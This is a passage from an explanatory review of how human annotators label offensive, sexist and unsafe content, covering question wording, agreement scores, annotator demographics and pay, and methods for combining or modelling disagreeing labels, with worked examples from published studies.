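Not every model did best on test labels from its own layout, although each should have if the layouts had given annotators different but consistent ideas of offensiveness. The models also differed less in how well they ranked tweets by how likely they were to be offensive. The layout may therefore have mostly affected how readily a model applies the label, and less which tweets it ranks as most likely to be offensive. Without a correct answer for each tweet, the experiment cannot show which layout is best.

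Annotators' answers can also drift during a task. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes a follow-up study in which annotators became less likely to label tweets as hateful or offensive as they worked through them. The effect was small, and the study measured it only in labels. It could still skew a training set if every annotator saw the tweets in the same order, because later tweets would receive fewer such labels. Randomising the order, as Eckman and colleagues recommend, spreads the effect evenly over the tweets but does not remove it.

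### Asking about facts or about rules

To enforce a rule automatically, a developer might ask annotators whether a picture or comment has a forbidden feature and treat every "yes" as a violation. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that this produces different labels from asking annotators whether the item breaks the rule, although asking about features seems more objective.

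Researchers invented simple rules for clothes, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule banned anything with at least one of three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. Some online workers saw only the list of features and marked the ones that were present, and the researchers counted any mark as a violation. Other workers read the rule and decided whether the item broke it. Each of the four settings had 2,000 items, and each item received 20 judgements of each kind.

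Asking about features produced more violations in all four settings. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Missing context does not seem to explain the difference. A third group, who were told the purpose of the judgements (such as deciding whether someone could wear the clothes in an office or school), still answered differently from the people who had read the rule.

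The evidence is much stronger for meals than for comments. The two groups' judgements differed significantly for 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments. Chance alone could produce significant differences for up to 5% of items in a test of this kind, so the results for individual comments are weak, although the groups' averages across all comments did differ.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" amounts to an accusation. Mistakes on individual features may also add up. Someone who wrongly marks each of three features in 10% of harmless cases will report a violation in about 27% of harmless cases, if the mistakes are independent. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because people who had read the rule also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

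The researchers trained models on both kinds of label and tested them on new items judged by people who had read the rule. In every setting, the models trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. The average loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from removing 50% to 95% of the data or adding errors to 20% to 40% of the labels. Results for comments varied considerably between training runs, and not every statistical test on them found a significant difference.

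This test favours models trained on rule judgements, because the test labels came from the same question as their training labels. The test suits a developer who wants to reproduce human decisions about violations, but one who wants to know whether a meal contains a lot of sugar should train and test on factual labels.

In a preliminary check, the harsher judgements affected comments about men and women similarly. The choice of label changed the predicted rate of violations by 13.5 points for comments that mentioned men and 14.6 points for those that mentioned women. Real rules might affect groups less equally. A dress code, for example, can concern clothes that mostly women wear.

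It is unclear how often developers make this substitution. Balagopalan and colleagues found that developers had used factual labels for systems that check clothing on construction sites and for systems that monitor online exams. They strongly suspect the practice is standard but say companies disclose too little to prove it.

### Writing the instructions

Instructions should make clear whether annotators are to give their own opinion or apply someone else's standard. Röttger and others showed that these two kinds of instruction also produce different labels, according to Balagopalan and colleagues. If a platform's policy defines hateful speech in detail, an annotator's honest opinion of a comment may still be the wrong label for a model that enforces the policy.

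Eckman and colleagues advise developers to avoid ambiguous terms, ask one thing at a time, keep definitions on the screen instead of behind a link, and test the instructions on a few annotators first. This advice comes from survey research and plausibly applies to labelling too. But Kern and colleagues used the same definitions in all five of their layouts, so their experiment does not measure how much clearer wording would improve a model. None of the layouts was clearly the best, so they suggest using several to keep the quirks of one from affecting the whole dataset.

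Developers who ask a language model for labels face the same problem with their prompts. According to Cui and colleagues, asking "Is this inappropriate?" instead of "Is this morally wrong?" can produce significantly different answers, and developers rarely review prompts as carefully as they review guidelines for human labellers.

Balagopalan and colleagues want developers to publish the exact questions they asked annotators, so others can judge which uses the labels suit. A developer who already has thousands of factual labels can test whether those labels are good enough by asking people who have read the rule to judge a few hundred new cases, then counting how often the model wrongly reports a violation.

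## How judgements differ between individuals and cultures

Annotators can still disagree when their instructions are clear. Suppose several are given the same definition of "offensive" and shown the comment "Nice work, genius". Without the post it replied to, they cannot tell whether it is praise or sarcasm. One annotator may be clicking through without reading. Another, who has often been mocked by strangers online, may see an insult where others see a joke. Someone who thinks adults should put up with rudeness may notice the insult and not mind it. A person who learned English at school may miss the sarcasm, and in some places the phrase is ordinary teasing.

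In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 works on annotator disagreement. They trace disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separate random variation from systematic variation, such as a habit that most of the annotators share.

### The agreement score

Suppose that two annotators, Ana and Ben, label the same 100 comments.

| | Ben: offensive | Ben: not offensive |
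|---|---|---|
| Ana: offensive | 20 | 5 |
| Ana: not offensive | 15 | 60 |

They agree on 80 comments, but they would agree on many even if they labelled at random. Ana chooses "offensive" 25% of the time and Ben 35%. At those rates, both would choose it by chance for 0.25 × 0.35 = 8.75% of comments, and both would choose "not offensive" for 0.75 × 0.65 = 48.75%. Chance agreement is therefore 57.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

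```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
      = (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575)
      = 0.53
```

Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. It also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels, and on a rating scale it can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one.

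Chance agreement depends on how common each answer is. If Ana and Ben had each labelled 12 comments offensive, with only two in common, they would still have agreed on 80 of the 100, but kappa would have been 0.05. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* when they asked annotators whether tweets could offend anyone and whether the tweets offended them personally. Annotators agreed 76% of the time on the first question and 74% on the second, but the kappas were 0.48 and 0.30, which imply chance agreement of about 54% and 63%.

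### Carelessness or principled disagreement

Two very different teams, in which everyone labels half of the comments offensive, can have the same agreement score. In a careless team, everyone has the same idea of what is offensive, but each person clicks the wrong button for one comment in ten. In a divided team, nobody makes mistakes, but the members belong to two equally large camps that disagree about 36% of comments.

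| | Careless team | Divided team |
|---|---|---|
| Two people give the same label | 82% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| One person gives the same label when asked again | 82% | 100% |

More attentive workers would eliminate the disagreement in the careless team but would not reduce it in the divided one. A developer can tell the two teams apart only by the last row, so it helps to show each annotator some items twice.

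Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and others in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some apparent disagreement between annotators therefore comes from individuals answering inconsistently. Repeating questions is an imperfect test of annotators, though, because someone who labels everything "safe" without reading is perfectly consistent, and so is someone who remembers their earlier answer. A careful reader may also change their mind about a borderline comment.

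Developers also look for other signs of carelessness. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe. In one part of the project, they removed 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), which analyses the DICES ratings, describes unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as another warning sign. Used alone, that test would exclude a sincere minority along with careless raters, so the DICES team checked each flagged rater's answers by hand before removing anyone. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error still needs more work.

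### Dialect and beliefs

Annotators may misjudge dialects they don't know well. Sap, Card and colleagues examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. The more a tweet's words resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

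The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection wrongly flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in English associated with white Americans. For the label "abusive" in the larger collection, the corresponding rates were 26% and 4.5%. Both classifiers had learned to associate African American English with these labels.

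These correlations do not prove that annotators misread the dialect. The tweets in the smaller collection came from searches for terms in a hate speech database, which may have brought in an unusual sample of African American English. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Sap, Card and colleagues had new annotators label 1,351 tweets under three conditions. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

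| What annotators saw | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and a prompt to consider the author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The extra information made annotators significantly less likely to say that a tweet could offend someone. Only the prompt about race significantly affected whether annotators said they were personally offended. Some annotators may have answered differently to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment shows an effect only on the labels.

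Three quarters of those annotators were white, but a later study casts doubt on whether hiring more Black annotators would help. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, of which five were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swear words. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English.

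Beliefs mattered most for the anti-Black posts. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists, rated these posts as less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so the scale accounted for about 26% of the variation between annotators. Black annotators rated the posts as slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), a difference that corresponds to only about 1% of the variation. A strong correlation with the scale was expected, because some of the posts express the beliefs it measures, but beliefs still accounted for far more of the variation than race did.

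In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. The researchers also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, the toxicity classifier used in several filtering studies. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more closely with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (0.17). The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot.

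### What counts as a safe chatbot

Most datasets have three to five ratings per item, too few to compare groups on any single item. DICES, a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, has far more. In one part, all 104 American raters who passed the quality check judged each of 350 conversations. In the other, raters in India and the United States gave each of 990 conversations 60 to 70 ratings.

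In one conversation, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when they returned. Seventy percent of the Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the white raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of violence against Black Americans explains the difference. However, they picked this conversation as an illustration, and with only 23 Black and 25 white raters, some of the 350 conversations would show large gaps by chance.

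The researchers fitted a multilevel model to all 1,340 conversations, which can estimate the effects of groups and combinations of groups while accounting for differences between individual raters and conversations. Race and gender had a strong combined effect on ratings, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters reacted most strongly to how harmful a conversation was, but only ten raters were Indigenous, too few to say much about Indigenous people in general.

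The crowd also often disagreed with professional raters. In the 350-conversation part, the crowd's majority label differed from an in-house safety expert's label for 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe" for 30% of conversations, and the reverse was true for 4%. The experts were among the staff who define the rating guidelines, so they may have been enforcing a stricter policy rather than spotting dangers that the crowd had missed.

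### Differences between countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated about 40 of 4,554 English social media comments on a five-point scale. Every comment received ratings from at least three people in each region.

Average ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. They were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the group of East and South-East Asian countries around China (both 0.80). The differences remained after the researchers accounted separately for age, gender and social status. Giving half of the participants a definition of extremely offensive language reduced the differences somewhat but did not remove them.

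The widest gap between regions, 0.39 points, is only about 0.3 standard deviations of the ratings within a region. The researchers' statistical model attributes the variation in ratings to these sources:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Differences between individuals | 39.5% |
| Differences between countries | 2.9% |
| Differences between regions | 0.7% |

The remaining 57% or so presumably reflects differences between the comments and everything the model could not explain.

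Participants also filled in a questionnaire about six moral values, which might explain the individual differences. Two of these values helped explain the regional differences: Care, which concerns avoiding harm to others, and Purity, which concerns avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination. People who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive on average. For Purity, the increase was 0.05 points.

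Xu and Jurgens overstate the result slightly when they cite this study as showing that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. The 39.5% covers all stable differences between individuals, including a habit of choosing high or low numbers, and moral values explain only part of it. Each point of Care corresponds to a difference of 0.14 points in offensiveness, so two people's Care scores would have to differ by nearly three points, on a scale from 1 to 5, to match the widest gap between regions. A safer conclusion is that a person's moral values predict how they will rate a comment somewhat better than their country does, which is a poor predictor.

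The figures for individual countries are less certain. Chinese participants averaged under 0.6, while those in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged over 1.2. But more than two thirds of the Chinese participants were aged 30 to 50, a higher share than in any other country. All participants also had to report high proficiency in English, which is not typical of people in Vietnam or Egypt, so the study may understate how much the countries differ.

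### Whether a group predicts a person

Researchers disagree about whether an annotator's age, gender or race can be used to predict their labels. They can disagree about this even if they agree that groups differ, because a real difference between groups may still predict individual answers poorly. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another, equally large, would call a comment offensive. In a sample of 1,000 people from each, a gap that size would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But guessing each person's answer from their group would be right only 55% of the time, and group membership would account for just 1% of the variation in answers. Inferring an individual's opinion from the group's average is called the *ecological fallacy*.

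In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how well models could predict individual annotators' labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. Their starting model had a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on roughly 20 of that person's labels. They then added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they randomly shuffled people between groups. The scores below are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that here gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight (100 is perfect).

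| Annotators | Personal layers only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |

Real groups were no better than random ones for predicting labels, for these or any other annotators. But the model already had examples of each person's labels, so the experiment could not show whether groups help to predict the labels of someone for whom it has no examples.

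In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, on subjects such as politeness and offensiveness. They trained the language model Llama 3 to predict each person's label from the text and one of several descriptions of the annotator. When the annotators in the test had also appeared in training, adding their age, gender, race and education improved predictions a little, while adding an identification number for each annotator improved them much more. For new annotators, the demographic details made almost no difference.

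The demographic details helped mainly with annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the data. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her labelling habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) used the same toxicity data as the 2023 study but reached the opposite conclusion. They argue that about 20 labels per person were too few to train separate layers, and that single attributes are too coarse. Their model used at least seven attributes at once and reached an F1 of 0.645, compared with 0.543 for a model with personal layers. On a hate speech dataset, the scores were 0.725 and 0.608.

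This is weak evidence that groups matter. The researchers kept the test comments out of training but not the annotators, and almost all the hate speech annotators appear in both sets. With so many attributes, most combinations probably belong to very few people, so the model may again have been using them to identify individual annotators. None of the five models in the comparison used shuffled attributes, which would have helped to rule this out.

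In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) tested shuffled attributes as well as real ones. They split a hate speech dataset into training and test sets in 1,400 ways, with no annotator or comment appearing in both sets. Demographic attributes helped most when annotators largely agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. In a favourable case, the AUC rose from 64.7% with text alone to 66.0% with real attributes, but fell slightly to 64.5% with shuffled ones. In an unfavourable case, real attributes made no difference. The real attributes therefore carried some information about annotators who were not in the training data, though not much. Adding attributes to the prompts of language models that had not been trained for the task lowered the AUC in five of six tests.

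The most recent study, *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), suggests why results vary so much. It distinguishes between predicting one person's label, a group's average and a whole panel's average. The researchers tested nine language models on three datasets, with and without annotators' profiles. Some runs only supplied the profile, while others also required the model to reason about how such a person might react. The right-hand column of the table shows the results with this reasoning, which were similar to those from the profile alone.

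| What the models predicted | Without profiles | With profiles |
|---|---|---|
| One person's label (accuracy, averaged over the two labels) | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| A group's average (squared error) | 0.263 | 0.235 |
| The whole panel's average (squared error) | 0.191 | 0.128 |

Their explanation is that personal quirks hide the effect of the profile when the target is one person, and cancel out in an average. If each of *n* people's answers varies around what their profile would predict with variance σ², then

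```
expected squared error = error in estimating the expected average + σ²/n
```

A profile can reduce only the first term. If σ² is 0.2, individual quirks add 0.2 to the error for one person but only 0.0025 for a panel of 81, the average number of ratings per conversation in the DICES data.

Part of the improvement may come from varying the answers, not from predicting each annotator more accurately. A model that sees only the comment tends to give the same answer for every annotator, so the average of its answers is close to 0 or 1. If 40% of a panel call a comment offensive, predicting "no" for everyone gives a squared error of 0.16. Predicting "yes" for 30% of them gives an error of 0.01, even if every "yes" is assigned to the wrong person. Repeating the test with profiles shuffled between annotators would show how much the correct profiles contribute.

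The same paper also measures how much human labels differ between groups. When different people labelled the same item, no single attribute accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in their labels in the 21-country data, 2.6% in a collection of Reddit comments or 1.7% in DICES. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, and overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

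The sceptics are therefore right about individuals. To learn how a particular person would label a comment, a developer should ask that person for some labels. But even a small difference between groups can skew a training set. In the example with 55% and 45%, a developer who hired only from the first group would record 55% instead of 50%.

### Who does the work, and what they are paid for

It is hard to establish who labels AI training data, because large technology companies hire through webs of contractors. Davani and colleagues describe the crowd workforce as disproportionately from the Global South. In *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of 346 papers, Munir, Mah and colleagues instead criticise recruitment that centres on Western countries. Each description may be accurate for a different kind of work, since academic researchers often recruit Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk.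 Those American workers are not a cross-section of the country. In the 641-person study of beliefs, 59% were liberal and 29% conservative, although the researchers had screened applicants for political diversity.

Equipment also affects who can take part. Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, while annotation platforms often require a desktop computer.

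The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes conditions in the United States, based on a survey of 160 data workers and 15 interviews. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter of the workers spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% received pay for such time. Somebody on median pay and hours who waited eight unpaid hours would earn about $11.80 an hour overall. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work. 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training for them. The union represents workers in this industry and its respondents were probably not a random sample, so the percentages may not apply to data workers in general. Still, they suggest that much of what looks like carelessness may come from the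 way companies organise the work.

Pay can also make annotators hide their opinions. According to Munir and colleagues, the threat of non-payment leads workers in the Global South to guess what the client wants. Suppose a client pays ten cents for a label only if it matches what most other annotators chose. An annotator finds a comment offensive but thinks there is a 70% chance that most others will call it harmless. Answering "offensive" would earn three cents on average, and "harmless" would earn seven. If everyone reasons like this, the agreement score rises even though no one's opinion has changed.

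High agreement can therefore mislead as well. Hiring in more countries may also add little variety if annotators in Nairobi are trying to answer as a client in California would. Davani and colleagues asked participants for their own views, so commercial labels may differ less between countries than those participants' labels did. Munir and colleagues do not estimate how many labels the fear of rejection changes. A company could measure this by guaranteeing payment to a random selection of its annotators, whatever they answer, and comparing their labels with everyone else's.

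## What is lost when many judgements become one label

Most training methods require one answer for each example, so developers need a rule for combining the labels of annotators who disagree. Every rule rests on an assumption about why the annotators disagree. If that assumption is wrong, the rule can discard a view that many people hold or make a shared mistake look certain.

### Common rules and their assumptions

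*Majority vote*, the most common rule, records whichever label most annotators chose. It works well if each item has one right answer, annotators are right more often than not, and their mistakes are independent. If each annotator mislabels 10% of comments, a majority vote of three annotators will be wrong on about 2.8% of them, and a vote of five on about 0.9%.

*Averaging* suits ratings on a scale, but the average is not always a fair summary. If half of the annotators rate a comment 0 for offensiveness and half rate it 4, the average is 2, the same as if they had all found it moderately offensive.

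*Consensus-only filtering* keeps the items on which everyone agrees and discards the rest, as if disagreement showed that an item was faulty. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) reports that an Algerian Arabic dataset on sexism was filtered this way. *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (2024) describes a less strict version, in which a label needs 70% of the votes and items without such a majority are labelled "disagreement".

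*Reliability weighting* gives more influence to annotators who seem more accurate. Since nobody knows the right answers in advance, a program has to estimate the answers and the annotators' accuracy together. In the classic version, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, it can start with the majority's answers. It then calculates how often each annotator matched them, recalculates the answers with more weight on the accurate annotators, and repeats both steps until the results settle. If there are two equally common labels, and an annotator is right with probability *a* whichever label is correct, the best weight is

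```
weight = log(a / (1 − a))
```

An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. One 90% annotator can therefore outvote five 60% annotators.

A later method called MACE assumes that an annotator either gives the right answer or is "spamming" (answering without regard to the item). *What is the ground truth?* (2021) explains that MACE gives less weight to annotators who seem less trustworthy but does not remove them. However, all these methods estimate an annotator's accuracy from agreement with the others, so sincere dissenters lose influence along with careless annotators.

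### What a larger panel does

Suppose a forum sends a post to raters chosen at random from its members. Of the members, 70% belong to a group that finds the post offensive with probability 0.2, and 30% to a group where the probability is 0.8. One random rater will say "offensive" 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of the time. A majority of three raters will say so with probability 3 × 0.38² × 0.62 + 0.38³, or about 32%.

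The table compares this divided post with two other cases. In one, careless raters each choose the wrong label 10% of the time. In the other, a comment is harmless in its own dialect, but no rater knows the dialect and each has a 90% chance of misreading the comment as an insult.

| Raters who vote | Divided post: labelled offensive | Careless raters: wrong label | Unfamiliar dialect: wrong label |
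|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 32% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 28% | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 101 | under 1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Adding raters removes random error in all three cases, but only the careless team's labels become more accurate. For the divided post, adding raters also removes the minority's view. A panel of 101 will almost certainly record "not offensive", although 38% of the forum, including most of the smaller group, would disagree. With these probabilities, the smaller group would have to supply more than half of the raters for the panel to reliably record "offensive".

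For the unfamiliar dialect, voting makes the wrong label more certain. Two of these raters would give the same answer 82% of the time, so the developer would see high agreement and have no reason to suspect an error. Adding more raters from the same pool would not help, but adding one who knows the dialect might.

Small panels can produce inconsistent labels. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that two posts with the same phrase can get opposite labels because different annotators happened to judge them. If two new panels of three judged the divided post, their majority labels would differ 44% of the time.

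Keeping only the posts on which all raters agree would distort the record further. Three raters would agree about the divided post only 29% of the time, and in about four fifths of those cases they would call it harmless. In a dataset made up of such posts, this filter would cut the share of offensive labels from 38% to 19%.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, tested reliability weighting in a simulation. They created 150 artificial annotators, with 80% in a majority and 20% in a minority, and varied the share of 500 items on which the two groups disagreed. Each item received five labels. Majority vote and four more elaborate methods, including MACE and Dawid and Skene's, recovered the majority's opinions accurately, but did worse on the minority's as the share of divisive items rose. This was to be expected, since each method returned only one answer per item. With five annotators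 drawn at random, the minority would outnumber the majority on only about 6% of items and be absent from about a third.

In the simulation, MACE's estimates of the annotators' competence correlated at 0.58 with their true competence, compared with 0.81 for NUTMEG, the researchers' own method. NUTMEG estimates a separate answer for each group, so it can discount careless people without discounting a whole minority. However, the simulation favours NUTMEG because every careful member of a group has the same opinion, as NUTMEG assumes, whereas real groups are much less uniform.

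### How models do on contested comments

Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, published in November 2026, measured how models' errors vary with disagreement among annotators, using 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. For each dialect, the same three native speakers judged whether each comment was sexist. The annotators were careful, and each gave the expected answer for at least 95% of hidden test comments that had a clear one. On average, they repeated their earlier label for 93% of the comments they saw twice. They still split two to one on 34% of the comments.

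The researchers trained two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, on the majority labels. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model, the annotators' definition of sexism and a few labelled examples. The three models' labels differed from the majority label on 30% to 45% of the contested comments and 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones.

Many of the errors on contested comments may not be real mistakes. When annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen annotator also contradicts the majority label a third of the time. The higher error rate on these comments doesn't show that majority voting caused the errors, because GPT-5.6 Terra had the same pattern without any training on these labels. Contested comments may simply be harder. But disagreement doesn't explain all the errors, since most models did worst on the Egyptian comments, where the annotators agreed most often.

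Scoring models against the majority label also hid what kinds of errors they made. On all three dialects together, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.799 and AraBERT 0.771 on macro-F1, which gives both labels equal weight (1 is perfect). But most of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were comments it wrongly flagged as sexist, including religious advice on modest dress that all three annotators had considered acceptable. The Arabic models missed 12% to 26% of the comments that all three annotators had called sexist, while GPT-5.6 Terra missed 3% to 11%.

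### Training on the disagreement itself

Developers can train a model on *soft labels*, which record the distribution of annotators' labels, instead of picking one label. If two of three annotators call a comment sexist, the training target is two thirds instead of "yes". Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model's predictions match the shares in its training data, so soft labels from many posts like the divided one would push its prediction towards 38%. Majority labels would push it towards 32% with panels of three, and almost to zero with panels of 101. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), researchers have found that soft labels improve predictions in several settings. However, a soft label does not record which annotators disagreed.

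Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept that information by giving a model a separate output for each annotator. The outputs share most of the model's layers, but each has its own small final layer, trained only on that annotator's labels. The shared layers are trained on everyone's labels. For a new text, the model predicts every annotator's label. A vote among these predictions can supply a single answer, so the annotators' labels don't have to be merged before training.

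The researchers tried this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. The new model had an F1 score of 59.5 against the majority labels, compared with 57.3 for ordinary training. More of the posts it flagged were hateful (59%, up from 50%), but it found fewer of the hateful posts (60%, down from 69%).

On six emotion-recognition tasks, separate outputs beat ordinary training on only two. They did better on four when the researchers kept only annotators with more than 1,000 labels, but the two methods' scores still largely overlapped across training runs. The clearer benefit was in measuring uncertainty, because in nearly every test the spread of the predicted labels matched the annotators' disagreement more closely than two standard measures of a model's uncertainty did.

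Bazaid and Zubiaga compared both alternatives with majority labels in a controlled training experiment. These are averages for MARBERT and AraBERT, each trained on all three dialects:

| Training target | Macro-F1 | Average gap between predicted and actual share of "sexist" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.765 | 25 points |
| Distribution of labels | 0.774 | 23 points |
| One output per annotator | 0.774 | 22 points |

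Neither alternative significantly changed macro-F1 in any of 16 comparisons, including those of models trained on a single dialect. Training on majority labels therefore made little difference to how well these models predicted the majority label.

Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgements on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. A model that became less confident about everything would show the same pattern. Neither alternative reliably identified which comments the annotators would disagree about. The Gab posts may have been an easier test because about 90% of them were not hateful, whereas the Arabic comments came from videos chosen to provoke debate about gender.

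A model with a separate output for each annotator also needs enough labels from each one. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tried to solve this by grouping annotators who tend to agree. They measured agreement between each pair of annotators on the texts both had labelled. A clustering algorithm then sorted the annotators into groups, usually three, and a vote within each group gave the group's label for each text. The model had one output per group, and a vote among the outputs gave its final answer.

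The study, published in May 2026, covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African. The researchers grouped annotators in only 15 of the datasets. In the others, the same few people had labelled every text, so each person counted as a group. The table gives average macro-F1 scores out of 100.

| Task | Trained on majority labels | One output per group |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 42.7 | 54.1 |
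| Emotion | 45.1 | 49.2 |
| Hate speech | 61.2 | 73.9 |

Several of the models trained on majority labels seem to have learned almost nothing, which makes the gains over them look large. On sentiment in Mozambican Portuguese, the majority-label model scored 26.5, about what it would have scored by calling every text neutral. On hate speech in isiZulu, it scored 21.0, when calling every post neutral would have scored about 23, and the model with separate outputs scored 89.7. In the six datasets where the majority-label model scored above 70, separate outputs added between 0.3 and 9.0 points, and less than 3.5 points in five of the six.

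The evidence that separate outputs help is therefore weaker than the averages suggest. Belay and colleagues also scored every method against majority labels, so their results cannot show whether grouping preserved minority views.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let developers decide whose judgement a classifier should imitate. They started with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. They trained a model to predict how any of the 17,280 raters would rate a new comment, using the text, the rater's identity and details such as gender and race.

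The developer then describes who should fill twelve seats on a jury, for example six women and six men. A program randomly picks twelve raters who fit that description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this for 100 juries and uses the median of their averages.

The jury model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard model, which makes the same prediction for every rater, was off by 0.90. A version that used raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning individuals' habits. The standard model's predictions were furthest from the ratings of Black raters, with an average error of 1.12 points, compared with 0.87 for white raters. The jury model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60.

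Gordon and colleagues also analysed juries designed by 16 online moderators. The share of non-white people was 2.9 times as high on these juries as among the original raters. The juries reversed about 14% of the standard model's decisions, more often on comments that had divided the raters. Whether the reversals were improvements depends on whose view should count, which the experiment could not settle. The researchers acknowledge that a developer could fill a jury with racists. Taking the median protects against a few badly predicted jurors, but not against an error shared by most of the jurors.

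Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, make the choice explicit with weights. Their model predicts how annotators from group *a* would label a text about group *t*, and the developer decides how much each group of annotators counts:

```
Pr(offensive) = sum over groups a of  weight(a, t) × Pr(offensive | text, a, t)
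```

For the divided post, weights of 0.7 for the larger group and 0.3 for the smaller group give 38%, and equal weights give 50%. If the post is about the smaller group and the developer counts only that group's judgements, the result is 80%.

Gupta and colleagues gave all the weight to annotators from the group that a post targeted. On one hate speech dataset, their model's macro-F1 was 0.65, against 0.55 for a method that adds the annotator's group to the text. The share of hateful posts that the model detected varied by 17 percentage points between racial groups, against 23 for the other method. The method requires annotators' groups but not their identities, which is better for privacy but means that the model cannot represent differences between members of the same group.

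### When one answer is right or necessary

Keeping every label also keeps the mistakes. If one of three annotators accidentally marks a harmless comment as offensive, a model trained on the soft label learns that the comment is one-third offensive. Developers who train on disagreement therefore still need to check for careless labelling, as Bazaid and Zubiaga did with test comments and repeated questions.

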